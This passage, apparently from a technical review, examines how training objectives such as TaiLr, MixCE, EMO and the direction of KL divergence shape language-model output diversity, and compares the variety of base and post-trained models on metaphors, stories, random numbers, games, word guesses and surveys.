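The size of these improvements is hard to explain from the loss itself. The best setting was γ = 0.0000001, so a token keeps at least 90% of its weight unless the model gives it a probability below about one in a million. The vocabulary had 5,000 tokens, so in a well-calibrated model, tokens that improbable would make up at most 0.5% of the text. The optimum is also nearly the same as under log loss. Any benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds, perhaps because a few very surprising tokens no longer cause large updates. The paper gives no error bars for this test,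 so chance differences between training runs could also explain the improvements.

The log-loss student may not be simply too spread out. Its samples were too improbable under the source, but they also overlapped with each other more than the training sentences did. Blending with common text could produce both results, since a student that reuses familiar phrases where they don't belong writes sentences that are improbable and alike. Self-BLEU, which measures this overlap, also tends to rise with the number of sentences compared, and the researchers drew 20,000 samples from each student but had only 10,000 training sentences. If they scored each set in full, the larger number of samples accounts for part of the difference in overlap between the student and the training data.

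With a larger source model, the advantage almost disappeared. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on 400,000 texts sampled from GPT-2 Medium. The transformer's samples had a perplexity under GPT-2 Medium of 138.35 with log loss and 137.59 with TaiLr, and held-out perplexity was 260.09 and 253.01, respectively. Since the samples' perplexity is below the held-out perplexity, this test doesn't show whether the transformer's samples were more or less probable than GPT-2 Medium's own texts.

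### Translation, headlines and stories

Ji and colleagues also compared TaiLr with other objectives on human text, including GOLD (Pang and He, 2021). GOLD treats the training texts as demonstrations for reinforcement learning. In practice, it gives each token a weight that rises with the model's probability for it. Translations and headlines are scored by their overlap with human references, and the last three columns are for stories.

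| | Translation | Headlines | MAUVE | Distinct four-word sequences | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 34.27 | 35.70 | 56.42 | 84.28% | 10.31% |
| GOLD | 34.68 | 35.79 | 15.44 | 46.98% | 28.23% |
| TaiLr | 35.05 | 36.24 | 64.64 | 85.56% | 9.73% |

TaiLr did best on every measure. It also raised the translation score of BiBERT, a stronger system, from 38.01 to 39.12. The translation and headline tests used beam search, as with loss truncation, so they would hardly detect a loss of variety.

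Stories are a better test of variety, and GOLD nearly halved the share of distinct four-word sequences in them. Its weights correspond to TaiLr at γ = 1. With a minimum weight of 0.2, which worked best for GOLD in these tests, the calculation above implies that an alternative with 30% probability in the data gets about 9% in the model. That optimum would be expected to reduce variety, though the calculation can't rule out other causes of the loss.

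TaiLr avoided the problem on stories because Ji and colleagues tuned γ down to 0.00001, and at that value the optimum is nearly the data distribution. MAUVE fell quickly as γ approached 1. The researchers attribute this drop to noise, since the next token in a story is hard to predict. The pull toward the most common token may also contribute, since it too is strongest when there are many plausible continuations.

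### MixCE and the cost of dropping entropy

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, arrived at a similar loss from a different starting point. They combined log loss with its reverse, which scores the model's own samples by their probability in the data:

$$-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log Q(x)]-(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log P(x)]$$

Huszár used the second term to represent a reader's judgment. He added a reward for entropy to keep the model from repeating a single text, which gave reverse KL. Zhang and colleagues leave out that reward, reasoning that log loss already keeps the model from becoming too narrow.

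Leaving out the model's entropy term from reverse KL moves the optimum. Suppose a question has two answers, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. With η at 0.5, a model that could match those probabilities exactly would give the more common answer about 82% of the time. A mixture of forward and reverse KL would keep it at 70%. This agrees with the paper's tests on artificial languages, in which the exact MixCE objective did slightly worse than a mixture of the two KLs.

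The exact objective requires the true probabilities, so for real text they use an approximation. It replaces log P with P, rewrites the average over the model's samples as an average over the data, and weights each token by its own probability instead of the probability of the whole text. The weight on each token's log loss becomes

$$\eta+(1-\eta)\,Q(w)$$

For the same question and η, this version gives the common answer a probability of about 77%. In the artificial languages, it did worse than the exact objective but generally better than log loss.

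A bias toward likely tokens can still help a model that is initially too spread out. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives human text a higher average probability than its own samples, which agrees with the earlier measurements of its entropy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on three kinds of English text, using either MixCE or log loss. Without truncation, samples from the MixCE models had higher MAUVE scores and a diversity closer to that of human text, and people preferred them. When the researchers tuned top-p sampling separately for each model, the two methods produced similar text, though the MixCE models needed less truncation. This suggests that MixCE training has much the same effect as truncated sampling.

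No choice of weight could remove the bias from this kind of loss. TaiLr and MixCE both score a prediction using only the probability it gave to the token that occurred. Every proper scoring rule of that kind is a version of the logarithm, so any other loss of that kind must favor some prediction over the true one.

### EMO and similar words

Ren and colleagues object that TaiLr and MixCE both amount to log loss multiplied by a coefficient, and that both treat every token other than the observed one as equally wrong. If the observed token is "happy", both methods penalize probability on "glad" as much as probability on "galaxy".

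Their alternative, EMO, uses the earth mover's distance. This is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between tokens, where a move costs less if the tokens have similar embeddings (the vectors that represent them in a pretrained model). An exact calculation is too slow for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so EMO uses an upper bound:

$$\sum_v Q(v)\,C(v,w)$$

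C(v, w) is the penalty for moving probability from v to the observed token w, so the sum is the average penalty for a token drawn from the model.

This bound has the same kind of flaw as the one-hot bound. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that when the target is a full distribution, the bound is lowest for a model that puts all its probability on the token with the lowest average cost. They give a corrected form, but it requires the true probabilities. When the target is a single observed token, the corrected form reduces to the original, and its average over a corpus is again lowest for a model that puts all its probability on one token. EMO avoids complete collapse because it also includes log loss, with equal weight.

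They tested all four objectives on 250,000 texts sampled from GPT-2 Large, whose probabilities are known, by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 model.

| | Perplexity on held-out texts | Perplexity of samples under GPT-2 Large | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 70.1 | 114.46 | 77.5 |
| TaiLr | 73.5 | 95.22 | 77.4 |
| MixCE | 74.4 | 79.46 | 78.4 |
| EMO | 74.9 | 55.85 | 83.4 |

All three alternatives made the samples more probable and coverage slightly worse. Compared with log loss, EMO raised the samples' log-probability by 0.72 nats per token and the loss on held-out text by 0.07. GPT-2 Large assigns its own texts a perplexity of at most 70.1, so samples from the first three students were still less probable than those texts. EMO's samples may have been more or less probable than them.

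EMO seems to raise held-out perplexity by making the model narrower, as lowering the temperature does. Ren and colleagues instead take the increase as a sign that the model recognizes a wider range of plausible tokens. But held-out texts contain plausible alternatives in their true proportions, so a model that had learned those proportions better would have a lower perplexity.

The comparison also puts TaiLr at a disadvantage by using γ between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas the best value for stories in TaiLr's own tests was 0.00001. At the higher values, the calculated optimum is close to collapse, yet TaiLr's held-out perplexity rose by only 3.4 points. Three passes of fine-tuning evidently leave a model far from that optimum, so the calculation shows which way the loss pushes the model but doesn't predict the result of a short training run.

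### Does the direction of KL matter in language models?

Developers can't compute reverse KL for human text, but they can in distillation, where a student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher model.

Papers on the subject usually describe forward KL divergence as mass-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) does. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the two directions are equivalent only when the student is capable enough and optimization is exact, conditions that are rare in practice. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best choice of divergence depends on the task.

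Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, tested the account directly. They distilled post-trained Qwen3 models of several sizes into a base model with 0.6 billion parameters, using math problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher, whether the student or the teacher generated the training texts. Using student-generated texts raised entropy, but the effect was only a third to a half as large as the effect of the choice of divergence. Each result comes from a single training run.

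Zucchet and Linderman also built a small softmax student model that had to learn a teacher's separate next-token distribution for each context. With few contexts, the student matched the teacher and the direction of KL made almost no difference. With more contexts, forward KL raised entropy above the teacher's and reverse KL usually lowered it. But reverse KL also raised entropy when there were too many contexts or the teacher's predictions were very spread out. So reverse KL is not always mode-seeking, even in a simple model, though Zucchet and Linderman saw no such reversal on average in the larger language models.

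For forward KL they prove an exact result. Averaged over the training contexts, a student at an optimum satisfies

$$H(Q)=H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$$

The proof depends on the student being able to multiply all its output scores by a common factor, which is the same as changing its temperature. At an optimum, a small change in this factor can't lower the loss. As in Braverman and colleagues' adjustment of whole texts, this makes the student's entropy equal to its log loss, which is the entropy of the data plus forward KL.

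Ordinary pretraining is a case of this, with human text as the teacher. A fully trained base model's average next-token entropy should therefore exceed that of the data by exactly the model's forward KL. The model can be too concentrated in some contexts but not on average. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on Pythia and on OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. After pretraining, entropy was very close to log loss at every model size, although developers usually stop before training converges.

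They conclude that pretrained models "tend to leak probability mass outside the support of the data distribution". The entropy result supports part of this, that the predictions are too spread out, but doesn't show where the extra probability goes. Suppose a model can't tell the small community that usually writes "lift" from everyone else, so it gives "elevator" a probability of 90% in every text. Its entropy and log loss are then both 0.47 bits, as the equation requires, while the average entropy of the data is 0.17 bits. The model is overdispersed, but all of its probability is on two words that both groups use. In the community's texts, it writes "elevator" nine times as often as the community does.

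## How varied base models are, before and after post-training

A base model's predictions can be too spread out on average and still be too concentrated in particular contexts. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) make the best recent case that this happens, in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. Chatbots tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests, and researchers usually blame post-training. Fortier and colleagues argue that the base model already has this tendency, and that post-training only reveals and strengthens it. They suggest that the objectives used to train language models may cause it.

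### One image for time

They tested the base versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, on metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For each topic and prompt, they sampled 100 short completions at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The plainest prompt had the form "Here is a metaphor about time: Time is". A second prompt listed three well-known metaphors first, such as "Love is a battlefield where nobody wins." A third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt, to imitate how a chat assistant begins an answer.

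With the plain prompt, the metaphors varied widely, comparing time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. With the assistant-style opening, one image often dominated. The table gives the most common image for each topic and its share of the completions.

| | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
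| OLMo 3 | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

Time is the extreme case; on the other four topics, the most common image averaged 34%. The contrast with the plain prompt is also less certain than it looks. Completions of that prompt often didn't take the form "time is a river", and the program that extracted the image sometimes failed to identify it, so it could have missed a common image.

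### Is 87% more than the human share?

Top-p sampling inflates these shares but doesn't create the preference. With p at 0.9, it multiplies a surviving token's probability by at most 1/0.9 at each step, so if "river" is the second token after "Time is", its share without truncation is at least 0.87 × 0.9², or about 70%. Fortier and colleagues tested the effect of truncation only on a fine-tuned model, where turning it off lowered the leading image's average share from 39% to 30%.

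The prompts also indicate what kind of text a base model is continuing. A list that includes "Love is a battlefield" probably comes from a collection of familiar metaphors, so a familiar one should come next. When Fortier and colleagues used a different set of three familiar metaphors as examples, 82% of the completions about time used "river", 17% used "thief" and 1% used anything else. With three less conventional examples, "river" fell to 27% and "thief" to 2%, and 26 other images made up the rest. A model that had collapsed onto "river" would have kept using it at a similar rate. Examples about nature also moved the metaphors toward seeds, mist and fog.

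Another problem with the assistant-style opening is that much of the recent text that begins "Sure! Happy to help." probably comes from chatbots, and some of it may have entered the training data. Fortier and colleagues mention exposure to such text as a possible reason why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. If chatbots wrote most of the training text with this opening, and they usually called time a river, a perfect model of that text would usually do so too. The base model would then be reproducing a pattern that earlier models acquired in post-training.

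The 87% figure shows real regression to the majority only if "river" appears in less than 87% of the training passages that follow the same opening. Nobody has reported this comparison, though OLMo 3's training data are public. Fortier and colleagues mention a preliminary finding that frequency in the pretraining corpus doesn't by itself predict convergence. This would be evidence against models simply reproducing their training text, but they give no figures and say they did not analyze the corpora directly. Overall frequency is also the wrong measure, as in the one-word census, because the comparison depends on how often writers choose "river" as a metaphor for time.

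The disagreement between the models is better evidence of amplification. Even with the largest correction for two truncated steps, the share of "river" in Llama 3.1 is about 70% and the share of "thief" in OLMo 3 is about 69%. These add up to more than 100%, so if both models learned from text with the same proportions, at least one of them must produce its most common image more often than that text does. Otherwise, their corpora must differ sharply in this context, which could happen if they contain transcripts from different chatbots.

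### Teaching a model a new metaphor

Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general instructions with answers and 30 metaphors. None of the 30 used the five topics or the images that the researchers were tracking. When asked for a metaphor, the model still developed favorites, which on average made up 39% of its answers on a topic.

The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common, that image's share reached only 1% to 12%. Metaphors about food, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", had no visible effect, although training went through the data 14 times. In a separate test, the sandwich metaphor had a visible effect only when the data contained five to seven copies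 of it.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Arithmetic explains much of this pattern without assuming that the base model had collapsed. Adding the favorite image raised its average share from 39% to 69%, which multiplies its odds by about 3.5. The same multiplication would raise an image at 3% to about 10%, but an image at 0.01% only to 0.035%, which is still too rare to appear in most sets of 100 samples. The experiment shows that the base model assigns some images a much higher probability than others, but a perfect model of human writing would do the same.

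The most common metaphors also changed with training. With the assistant-style prompt, the Llama base model's were a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After fine-tuning, they were a photograph, a map and a compass. OLMo 3's base model usually described time as a thief, but in the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its post-trained versions, time is always a river. They suggest that a base model has several common associations, and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data determines which one appears. On that account, post-training does more than reveal a single preference.

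To measure the post-training stages, they collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from four models of the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The average similarity between answers, where 1 means identical in meaning, was already 0.71 to 0.81 after instruction tuning and ended at 0.81 to 0.84. Most of the similarity was therefore present before preference optimization. These measurements exclude the base models, which need different prompts, so we can't tell from them how much of the similarity came from instruction tuning itself.

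### What post-training removes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model with 12 post-trained versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, math problems, code and stories. For each prompt, they sampled 16 outputs at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and measured the average difference in meaning between them.

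The base model scored 0.32, the final reasoning version 0.12 and the final chat version 0.11. By another measure, the 16 outputs contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers before post-training and 1.8 after it. The comparison probably understates the base model's variety, since its recommended temperature is 1. The same base model called time a thief in 85% of completions, so a model can strongly prefer one cliché and still be much more varied overall than its post-trained versions.

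Most of the loss in diversity came from supervised stages. The next table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| | Instruction tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat version | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

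The reasoning version was instruction-tuned on answers written by only two other models. The chat version started from that tuned model and trained on answers from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Asking the reasoning version to answer without its reasoning steps restored none, so the loss came from what the model had learned and not from the format of its answers.

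Instruction tuning normally uses log loss, as pretraining does, so Karouzos and colleagues describe the narrowing as maximum-likelihood training on a low-entropy target. With log loss, a model trained on varied web text remained varied, the same model became narrow when trained on two systems' answers, and broader data partly reversed the change, as one would expect from a loss that rewards matching the training data, however varied the data are.

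Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On a set of grade-school math problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the reasoning version 93%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with correct answers only. The share of the drop in diversity that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on math, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. A base model can therefore look varied partly because it makes many different mistakes.

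For stories, which have no correct answer, post-training reduced the number of distinct outputs from the equivalent of 6.9 to about 2.6. A language model used as a judge rated the post-trained stories better more than 97% of the time. Their wording became more varied even as their content became more alike. For the reasoning version, a score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting repeated phrases alone would therefore have made the post-trained model look more varied than the base model. The base model's low score for phrasing may partly reflect repetition, which low temperatures encourage.

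### Larger models, before and after

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that a pull toward typical text was less visible in larger base models than in smaller ones. If maximum-likelihood training caused such a pull, it should be at least as visible in larger models, because they fit their training data more closely. The researchers compared four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion, each with its official instruction-tuned version. They had the base models continue the words "Once upon a time" and asked the tuned models for a story with that opening. Another language model labeled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels.

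Springer and colleagues found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. They credit earlier researchers with first reporting the trend in tuned models. When they asked the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, variety increased but remained below that of the base models. In the Llama family, variety stayed roughly constant across sizes, instead of falling, when they asked for several stories at once.

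The rise in the base models probably doesn't come from more random word choices. Larger models have a lower log loss, and in the pretrained models that Zucchet and Linderman checked, next-token entropy stayed close to log loss at every size. A larger model would then be more certain about the next word while still varying the setting and plot more. The blending view could explain this, because a small model that has learned little about rare settings and characters would use common ones instead. The researchers had no matching set of human stories, so more varied locations could bring a model closer to human writing or make it more varied than human writing.

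Their fine-tuning results again suggest that the data reduces variety. Models that fitted the post-training examples more closely were less varied, and adding examples reduced variety further. Larger models can fit those examples better, which would explain why they lose more variety. The researchers then pretrained models on documents with short notes about their topics and other content. In post-training, the models learned to write answers from such notes but not which notes to choose. On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and the base model. Much of the collapse seems to come from learning the narrow range of subjects in the post-training data.

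### Numbers, games and poems

Some tasks have a known ideal distribution. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for a random integer from 0 to 10. At each size, they collected 1,500 valid answers from each of five models: the base model, Meta's instruction-tuned version, and three versions post-trained with another recipe, Tülu 3.

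The base models' answers were much closer to a uniform distribution than the post-trained models' answers. The post-trained models' deviation from uniform, measured by a chi-square statistic, was roughly ten times as large or more, mainly because they favored 7. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, and the larger base model was less uniform than the smaller one. People also favor 7 when they try to choose at random, so a model could have learned the preference from human text. Because an accurate model of how people respond would not be uniform, closeness to uniform measures success at the task of choosing uniformly but is weak evidence of how well a base model matches its corpus.

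The researchers also asked the models for sequences of ten integers. The base models' sequences most often contained three repeats, as random sequences do. The post-trained models' sequences most often contained no repeats, which happens in only about 0.15% of random sequences.

The researchers had models play two games in which unpredictability protects a player from being exploited. They sampled the models' moves at temperature 1 without truncation. Each model played against a program that could see the model's probabilities and chose the best reply to its most likely move. In the hiding game, the model picked one of several places to hide and the program searched one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

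| | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Best post-trained model | −25.4 | −21.3 | −13.0 | 6.2 |
| Worst post-trained model | −40.1 | −50.1 | −55.2 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column, though they were far from random. In rock paper scissors, they typically gave their most likely move a probability near 0.5 instead of one third. As with the number 7, they could have learned this habit from people. The test compares them with an ideal player, not with the moves people describe in writing.

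For poetry, West and Potts used three of the 70-billion-parameter models, the base model and two post-trained ones. Crowd workers made 720 comparisons between pairs of four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The base model produced the poem ranked most original on all four topics, the poem readers liked best on only one, and the most pleasant poem on none. There were five poems per model on each topic, and counting only the top poem favors a model with uneven output. The base model's poems had the worst median rank for readers' preference, 10.5 out of 15. The results show that sampling from the base model can produce unusual poems, but the study used too few poems to measure how much more varied its output is.

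### Guessing the next word

A more direct test compares a model's next-word probabilities with how often people guess each word. *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) used the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 short passages. The researchers tested a base model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and a post-trained model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. At each point in the test passages, they drew 40 samples from each model and calculated the total variation distance between the samples and the human guesses.

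| | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| Fine-tuned on the passages | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Fine-tuned on the most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| Fine-tuned on all guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |

The distance between two groups of about 20 human guesses was 0.443, which is large because small samples differ by chance. Two groups of 40 would probably have been closer, so GPT-2's distance from people probably exceeds the chance level by more than the measured difference of 0.164.

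The much larger Mistral model was further from the human guesses than GPT-2, a small base model from 2019. Total variation distance doesn't show whether a model's predictions are too varied or too concentrated, but Groot and colleagues found that fine-tuning on all guesses made Mistral's predictions more varied and let it produce many more of the words people had suggested. This suggests Mistral had been too concentrated. The direction of GPT-2's error is less clear.

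The researchers suspect that models match people poorly because training data rarely contain several continuations of the same context. Having only one continuation gives a noisier estimate than having 40 would, but it doesn't bias log loss. The type of data may matter more. People guessing the next word tend to choose an expected one, while an author may write a surprising one. Even a perfect model of written text could therefore differ from people's guesses, and fine-tuning on the original passages would not fix that.

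### Survey answers and the order of the options

Opinion surveys seem well suited to testing whether a model favors a majority. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares base and post-trained models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center with the answers of American demographic groups. The base models' answers were closest to those of lower-income, politically moderate and Protestant or Catholic respondents. The answers of models trained with human feedback were closer to those of more liberal, educated and wealthy people.

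In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found a simpler explanation than the first set of groups having written more of the training data. They put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 base and post-trained models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They read off the probability of each answer letter as the next token, without sampling, and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1.

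Many models favored the letter A whatever it stood for, especially those with at most a few billion parameters. Averaging over different orders of the options made the base models' answers almost uniform on every question. The census answers were far less even on some questions. For instance, most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year.

The groups that earlier research had found closest to the base models were those whose own answers were closest to uniform, so a model that chose at random would appear to agree with them most. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were also closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4, which resembled people most, gave answers closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

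Averaging over option orders can turn very concentrated predictions into near-uniform answers, so such answers aren't necessarily a sign of overdispersion. Suppose a model always chooses A on a yes-or-no question. It gives "yes" a probability of 100% when "yes" comes first and 0% when it comes second, so the average is 50%. Each prediction has zero entropy, but the average has the maximum. Larger base models also gave more even answers before averaging, so averaging doesn't fully explain their results.

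The multiple-choice format also makes the census a doubtful standard for judging pretraining. In web text, a question with lettered options probably comes from a test or quiz more often than from a completed survey, and the correct letter varies. When a base model can't predict the correct letter, it lowers its expected loss by spreading probability over the letters. Its answers are therefore weak evidence of which opinions it would express when continuing an essay or a forum post.

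### Free answers from people and chat models

Wang and colleagues asked for free-form answers instead of offering lettered options. They recruited 3,200 people and compared their answers with those of models prompted to speak as a member of one of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability. The nine questions covered subjects such as immigration, offensive messages and life as a member of the group. For each group and question, they collected 100 answers from people and 100 from each model at temperature 1.

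On nearly every measure, the models' answers were less varied than those of the people in the group. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. When answering as non-binary people, many models described the same difficulty, which was that other people ignored their pronouns. The human participants also wrote about disagreements over who counts as non-binary and about using more than one set of pronouns.

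To test for misportrayal, the researchers also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. They then used six measures to compare each of the four models' answers with these imitations and with the group's own answers. On the question about life as a member of the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

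The four models were Llama-2-Chat, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a fine-tuned version of the original Llama. The researchers chose Wizard Vicuna to show that the problems also occur without alignment training, because its fine-tuning data left out answers that refused or moralized. But it was still fine-tuned on example conversations, and the OLMo 3 results show how much variety that stage alone can remove. Because all four models were post-trained, their results can't show how varied a base model's answers would have been.

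When researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, its answers contained as many unusual words and word pairs as the human ones only at 1.4, where its output became incoherent, with strings such as "resir' potions cutramTes". Even then, the answers were less varied by the three measures of meaning and opinion. Raising the temperature spreads probability over tokens to which the model already gives some probability, which can produce nonsense long before it produces an opinion that the model rarely expresses. Llama 2 also has a base version, so researchers could separate the effect of pretraining by having that version continue first-person essays on the same questions at temperature 1.
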